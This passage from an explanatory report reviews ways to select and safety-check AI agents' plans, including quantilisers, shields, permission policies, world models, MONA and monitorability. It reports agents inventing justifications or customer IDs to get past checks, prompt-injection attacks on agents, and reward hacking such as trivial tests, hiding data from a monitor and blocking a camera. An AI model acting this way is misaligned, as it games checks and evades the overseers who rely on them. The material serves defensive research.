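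An agent can approximate this by drawing 100 drafts and picking one at random from the ten with the highest scores. The bound still holds, with the generator as the trusted distribution. Best-of-10 satisfies the same bound, since it never makes an output more than ten times as likely as the generator does. But the quantiliser's choice has an average rank of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10. *When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that no other rule with this bound achieves a higher expected score.

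The next table compares the rules on the earlier example, where the top-scoring 5% of candidates are worthless, and on an evaluator that ranks every candidate correctly. The regularised rule here has β = 0.125 and uses each candidate's rank as its score.

| Rule | Top 5% worthless | Accurate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| One random candidate | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Best of 4 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Best of 50 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
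| Regularised | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.05 | 0 | 0.98 |

Caution worsens results when the evaluator is accurate, and a quantiliser with a badly chosen q can do worse than a random choice. Its guarantee limits the expected harm but doesn't ensure a good result.

### Where quantilisers fail

A quantiliser's safety depends on its trusted distribution. If 10% of the plans in that distribution are catastrophic and the evaluator ranks them highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks a catastrophic plan every time. The bound allows this, because it limits the probability of catastrophe only to ten times 10%, which is 100%. People's past actions may be a reasonable source of plans for routine work, but a language model's drafts are not safe just because they are typical of the model. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions should come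 from.

A quantiliser is also of little use for tasks that people almost never do well. If only one trusted plan in a million would succeed, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the harm expected from an ordinary trusted plan.

The bound applies to a single choice. A disaster might require five particular steps in a row, each of which the trusted distribution takes 10% of the time. Sampling from that distribution would cause the disaster about once in 100,000 attempts. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 that chooses each step separately could take all five with certainty, because the factor of 10 applies at every step. Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the developers need a trusted distribution of complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to successive choices, but has to assume that the harm from each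 choice is independent of the others, which rules out this kind of disaster.

Small risks accumulate over many decisions, even when they are independent. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance of wiping the database at each decision has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions.

The proof also assumes that the score leaves out only harms. If it also leaves out large benefits, the trusted distribution may look harmless on average only because the harms and benefits cancel out, and the quantiliser may keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits aren't, taking the highest-scoring action can be better.

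*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation as a main safety measure, because it makes an agent worse at everything it plans, including harmless tasks. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which combining this limit with approval of individual steps prevented multi-step reward hacking. Worse performance is a fair objection to limiting optimisation in an agent that writes drafts its user will check anyway. The objection is weaker for the few actions that could do serious harm, and developers can apply a stricter rule to those alone.

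### Matching the rule to the error

No selection rule is best for every evaluator. Fuzzing, labelled winners and a separate panel can help developers identify which kind of error they are dealing with.

| Evaluator's error | Suitable response | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Small random errors, equally large for all candidates | Ordinary best-of-N, without taking the winner's score at face value | The errors really are no larger for bad candidates |
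| Different evaluators make different mistakes | Average them, or penalise disagreement | Few shared errors |
| The highest scores are misleading | Stop early, or use soft or regularised best-of-N | Known true values for a sample, renewed when the generator changes |
| Unreliable on unusual candidates | Penalise unfamiliarity | Good candidates look ordinary |
| Rare, severe errors in unknown places | Quantiliser | A trusted distribution where catastrophic plans are very rare, and few linked choices |
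| A bug that a generator can exploit repeatedly | Repair the evaluator before training or selecting with it | Somebody finds the bug first |
| Wrong candidates usually score higher than right ones | Don't select with this evaluator | A test on the agent's actual kind of work |

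## How can a selected plan be checked for safety before it is carried out?

Every selection rule in the previous section picks one of the generator's candidates. A safety check instead compares a single plan with a fixed limit, and it can reject every candidate, including the one that would do the task best.

A good selector can be useless as a safety check. The robot evaluator that Hsieh and colleagues trained always runs one of its two drafts, even if both are unsafe. It learned only from whether earlier attempts succeeded. If the robot had knocked over a glass while putting the toy on the plate, the attempt would still have counted as a success, so a high score is no evidence that the glasses are safe.

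### Filtering before selecting

Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are unsafe, and a check catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 plans, 100 are unsafe and 10 of those pass, along with 9,405 of the 9,900 safe plans. About 0.11% of the plans that pass are unsafe.

Now suppose that unsafe plans always look the most useful, perhaps because they skip a slow precaution, and that the agent picks the best of 16 plans that passed. It makes an unsafe choice whenever at least one of the 16 is unsafe, which happens with probability

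1 − (1 − 0.00106)^16 ≈ 1.7%.

That is worse than carrying out a random unchecked plan, though much better than taking the best of 16 unchecked plans, which would be unsafe 15% of the time. To bring the unsafe rate back down to 0.11%, the check would have to catch 99.4% of unsafe plans. Selecting first and checking only the selected plan doesn't help, since about 1.8% of the selected plans that pass would be unsafe.

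This is the worst case. Suppose instead that only a tenth of the unsafe plans look better than every safe plan, and the rest look so poor that the agent would never choose them. If the check is equally likely to miss any unsafe plan, only one of the 10 attractive unsafe plans passes, and about 0.17% of the agent's choices are unsafe. If the check misses exactly those 10, 1.7% of the choices are unsafe, as before. Both checks catch 90% of unsafe plans, so they would score equally well in a test on a random sample.

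A check that learned from the same signal as the selector is likely to share its errors and approve the plans it overrates. The check should therefore be based on something else, such as written rules, physical limits, or examples that people have labelled for harm rather than success.

### Shields

A *shield* is a program that stands between a learned agent and its environment and blocks actions that would break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "never open the second valve until the first has closed". The shield needs the rules, a simplified model of the environment, and a record of the agent's inputs and outputs. It doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so even a neural network that nobody understands can have a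 simple shield. The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the simplified model specifies when each action is unsafe.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents that follow a company manual. In its example, an agent books business trips under three rules. It must check the distance before any booking, it may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and it may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Without a shield, agents often made up an urgent reason for business class, or never booked anything.

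The system first translates the manual into temporal logic, then treats the task as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or leaves no way to comply later. Ending the task before the booking is made is also unsafe. A separate solver checks details such as the ticket class. When the shield blocks a call, it returns the rule and suggests a call that would make progress, such as one that checks the distance first.

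The table shows how often two commercial models completed a task correctly in all five of five attempts.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With shield | Haiku 4.5 alone | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each set has only about 50 tasks, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but all eight comparisons go the same way. The shield outperformed three other guards. Those guards mostly block calls without suggesting what to do next, so agents often repeated the blocked call.

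The translation into formal rules is the weak point. One language model writes the rules, another writes test cases from the manual, and both revise until they agree. Anand and colleagues note that agreement is only some evidence that the rules are right, and weaker translating models led to lower compliance. Another model must turn free text, such as the user's request, into facts the rules can use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods and calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning.

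### Backup controllers

Engineers who build physical machines use a related method called *runtime assurance*. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the machine reaches a state that the simple one couldn't recover from. The Simplex architecture is the best-known version. In the similar *doer-checker* design, a complex component proposes actions and a simpler one approves or blocks them. The safety argument depends on the checker and the backup controller, so the complex component can be a neural network.

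Wan and colleagues describe a version for cars in dense city traffic. The car follows its intended path only while a second path, branching off from it, would take the car to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. The software computes this second path during the drive. In another method, every path the robot may choose ends with braking to a stop, and the developers calculate in advance all the positions the robot could reach while following it, allowing for steering errors. If no new path passes the check, the robot finishes the last one that did and stops. The calculation is cautious, so it also rejects some safe paths.

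A third method protects a person working beside a robot arm by allowing a movement only if the arm can stop completely before the person could get within its reach. In simulation, the robot learned a better policy when it trained with this check, because collisions no longer cut its attempts short.

These guarantees can cover every path that the model of the machine allows, which testing cannot do. They hold only if the model's braking distances are correct and the sensors detect the person. Replacing an exact calculation with a neural network's estimate removes the guarantee unless someone verifies the network separately. Wan and colleagues cite one well-known filter whose experiments omitted this verification.

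Software agents often can't make a situation safe by stopping, the way a car often can by braking. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so its developers would need a verified way to restore the original.

### Permission policies for software agents

Permission policies check each tool call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining these policies with spending caps, trial runs, and human approval for anything irreversible.

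*Progent* (2025) introduced a language for such rules. A policy might let an agent send money only to a particular account. In the main experiments, a language model wrote a new policy for each user request, and attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. The policies cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. Most failures on the second came from harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that if a language model updates a policy during the task, the policy depends on that model ignoring the hidden instructions.

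*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) writes the rules once, from a company's policy document. A language model extracts candidate rules, then an ordinary program checks them for defects, and it found many. For example, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Only 10 of 79 candidate rules survived for an airline and 5 of 53 for a shop.

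The finished rules take microseconds to apply and use no language model. They rely only on facts from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't bypass them by making up an urgent reason. The table shows the number of the agent's tool calls that changed a booking or an order.

| | Calls that broke the policy | Calls that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, no rules | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
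| Airline, with rules | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Shop, no rules | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Shop, with rules | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |

The number of compliant calls hardly changed for the airline and rose for the shop, so the rules mostly removed violations without stopping useful work. The researchers, who work for a company, were testing their own system. The size of the effect also depends on how they read the clause about customers' confirmation. Without the rules, the airline agent broke the policy in 66.3% of calls, or 36.8% on a looser reading.

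The team also reran Progent on a benchmark of banking tasks, using the same small open model to act as the agent and to write Progent's policies.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

The 16 ordinary tasks are too few to show that NOMOS interferes less than Progent. Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict who received the money. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to accounts that the user named or had paid before. It blocked the attackers' account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. A rule about where an account number came from can't distinguish that bill from a forged one.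 In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to someone the user had paid before, which the NOMOS rule permits.

Other rules need a judgement that no simple program can make. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of an assistant that must not email personal information to unapproved recipients. Software can check the recipient exactly, but a fallible evaluator has to decide whether the text contains personal information. Ray shows that, for a fixed set of information about each email, any given rate of misses has a lowest possible rate of false alarms. Rewording the evaluator's instructions or adding evaluators that read the same information can't lower that minimum, but giving them more information may.

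### After an action is blocked

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on airline and shop tasks. In the strictest version, the model planned an action, wrote the tool call, and then checked it against the company's policy. The check intercepted up to 94% of violations according to the abstract, or violations in up to 94% of episodes according to the introduction. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, they succeeded 21% of the time at best, and almost never on the harder shop tasks. In many of the tasks they completed, they got past the identity check by inventing a customer ID. The checked agents produced 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as an unchecked agent.

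This poor result comes from one design, so it doesn't prove that blocking can't work. The same model planned, acted and checked, so it was likely to approve its own mistakes. After three rejections in a row, the system also carried out the last rejected attempt to keep the episode going. Similarly, when Hsieh and colleagues tried commercial models as evaluators, the robot ran its first draft if the model repeatedly failed to return a valid answer. Running an unapproved action is reasonable in an experiment about usefulness, but a safety check should stop any action that hasn't been approved. MENTOR and NOMOS, which separate the rules from the agent, improved or preserved task success overall.

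Even a fairly accurate check can often interrupt a long task. If it wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, an agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 safe actions without a block. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without an attack and 2.4 in episodes with one, so most of the disruption fell on harmless work. In a more controlled test, the shield added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

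A strict check can also prevent an agent from repairing damage. *SiLR* (2026), which tests agents on electricity grids, points out that a check that approves only actions ending in a safe state will block any repair that takes several steps. If two power lines are overloaded and each action can relieve only one, the first action leaves the grid unsafe, so the check rejects it. A better rule allows states the system can still recover from, but the check then has to predict what can happen next.

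Developers also can't evaluate a gate only on recordings of an agent that worked without one. Ray proves that such recordings are not enough in general, because a blocked agent then proposes actions it would never otherwise have tried. Turn-level selection has the same problem, as the earlier example of the untested draft showed.

### Rehearsing a plan in a world model

An agent could also try out a plan in a world model and carry it out only if the predicted result is acceptable. Unlike a permission rule, this can catch a harmful effect that nobody thought to forbid, if the model predicts the effect and something recognises it as harmful.

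*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict in words what a web page, program or user will do next. In the simplest safety check, the model predicts the result of one action, and the agent goes ahead only if the predicted result is good. Language models are unreliable at predicting results without special training. After training on recorded interactions, they predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in highly structured settings such as text games, but they are much less accurate in open-ended ones such as online shopping.

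Prediction errors accumulate over longer plans. At 99% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a 20-step prediction is entirely right 82% of the time and a 50-step one 61%. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for safety, because recordings of ordinary work contain few disasters to learn from. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that language models often failed to predict side effects that spread through an organisation's software systems. An overseer would most want to know about these effects before approving a command.

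A check can allow for the model's errors if someone has measured them. Wan and colleagues describe a method by Lindemann and colleagues that predicts how close a machine will come to breaking a formal rule. Suppose a robot must stay 0.5 metres from a person, and the model predicts a distance of 0.8 metres. If the model's error was below 0.2 metres in 95% of past cases, the robot will keep at least 0.6 metres away about 95% of the time, so the plan passes. This guarantee, like that of the calibrated pass marks in the previous section, no longer holds if the robot trains against the check or searches for plans that pass it.

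An agent should check its plan with something other than the world model it used to choose the plan, because that model would repeat any error that made the plan look best. A program that encodes the environment's rules is a better check where those rules are known. A copy of the real system is better still, although it can't show how the plan would affect customers, other companies or anything else outside the copy.

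### Approving steps by foresight

A plan can also be dangerous because its early steps corrupt the evaluation of the later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents that don't learn such plans. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise

reward now + expected future rewards.

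MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to, so an agent can learn to prepare for the future only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. If a strange first step leads to a good result ten steps later, that result adds nothing to the step's reward.

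In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and then for a program that passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, which a trivial program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA gave a lower measured reward but much better programs. The reward for writing tests didn't include the later reward for passing them, so the model gained nothing by making the tests easy.

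Two other settings gave similar results. In one, a model learned to hide an applicant's nationality in its notes on a loan application so that it could use this information later without a monitor noticing. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world blocked a camera so that it could score twice for one task. MONA prevented both, but the multi-step cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes.

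Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the MONA objective gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, so a single bad action that looks good remains a problem. It could also pursue a harmful plan for reasons that this training didn't create. An agent trained with MONA won't learn excellent plans that nobody understands in advance, like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players. Because of this limitation, the team doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems.

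MONA changes what an agent learns to propose, but it doesn't block any actions once the agent is in use. Developers could also require the overseer's approval before each real action, but for a plan with hundreds of steps that would take a lot of the overseer's time. Its experiments were also small. The two with language models had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model.

### Guarantees from a model, a specification and a verifier

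Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee for far more general systems. Ray describes current runtime guards as early instances of "guaranteed-safe AI", a programme that Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. These proposals combine a world model, which describes what an action can cause, with a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that a plan meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the plan, just as nobody has to trust the author of a proof that a proof checker accepts.

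One objection is that nobody can write the specification. Language models struggle to translate a planning problem correctly, and "does no serious harm" is much harder to define than "checks the distance before booking". A specification can also be impossible to analyse. Ray shows that for a fairly simple class of rules with counters that can go up and down, no general procedure can determine whether the rules allow the agent to do anything. A procedure can determine this if the counters only go up, and such counters are enough for many spending limits.

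Critics also doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Suppose a proof limits the risk of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof then guarantees only that the overall risk is below about 1%. Improving the proof doesn't help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the model.

Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to describe the whole world, because it can overestimate what might go wrong, as the braking calculations do, or cover a single task, such as controlling a machine in a closed factory. This reply is good where people can limit what the system affects, but less convincing for an agent that writes to people, moves money and runs code on the internet. There, a model that overestimates the risks would rule out nearly everything. Dantas and colleagues found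 no current method that is reliable, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while leaving the agent useful. They also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very weak, because only one or two studies support each of the seven.

### What a check of single actions misses

An agent can do harm through steps that are harmless on their own. It might copy a customer list into a shared folder on Monday and make the folder public on Tuesday. A check that covers only the current action would pass both steps.

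One remedy is for the check to keep a record of earlier actions. In Ray's example, an assistant may send each recipient only a certain amount per day, so the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit. If the limit is $1,000, the gate blocks a third payment of $400, even though that payment alone is under the limit. The record helps only with combinations of actions that the rules describe, so the same agent could still send $400 to each of 50 accounts that belong to one person, unless the policy also limits the total across recipients.

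Ray proves that a gate which must let all compliant behaviour through can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite moment. Such a gate can't enforce "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation", because at any time the confirmation might still be coming. A gate can hold each payment until the confirmation arrives, but that is a stricter rule, and it would also stop an agent that meant to pay first and confirm afterwards. According to Dantas and colleagues, guarantees from current runtime checks cover only single steps or short sequences.

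Effects that the world model leaves out are harder to catch. A model of a company's servers can show that a plan frees disk space and keeps every program running, but not that the files it deletes are evidence in a lawsuit. Rehearsing the plan more times wouldn't reveal this. Someone who knows about the lawsuit has to add it to the model or review the plan.

A plan can also be too complex for the checker to analyse. A permission policy that checks only tool names and inputs treats a 3,000-line script as a single call to run a file. The checker can refuse scripts it can't analyse, or require the agent to split the work into steps that a person or program can follow. Both options make the agent somewhat less useful. Approving any plan without an obvious fault restricts the agent less, but it rewards the agent for writing plans that are hard to read.

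### When the checker is another model

When no formal rule fits, developers often use a language model as a monitor. It can read the agent's reasoning, like the monitors described earlier, but it can also read the agent's actions and stop one before it does harm. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that people can tell from the available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

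In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used pre-release tests of models to track the properties that make monitoring possible. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitoring matters because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, they didn't.

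A decline in monitorability weakens some checks much more than others. A spending limit or a braking calculation works the same way whether or not the agent explains its reasoning. A monitor that judges why an agent proposed an unusual command depends on evidence from the agent, such as its written reasoning, and written rules are least likely to cover such commands.
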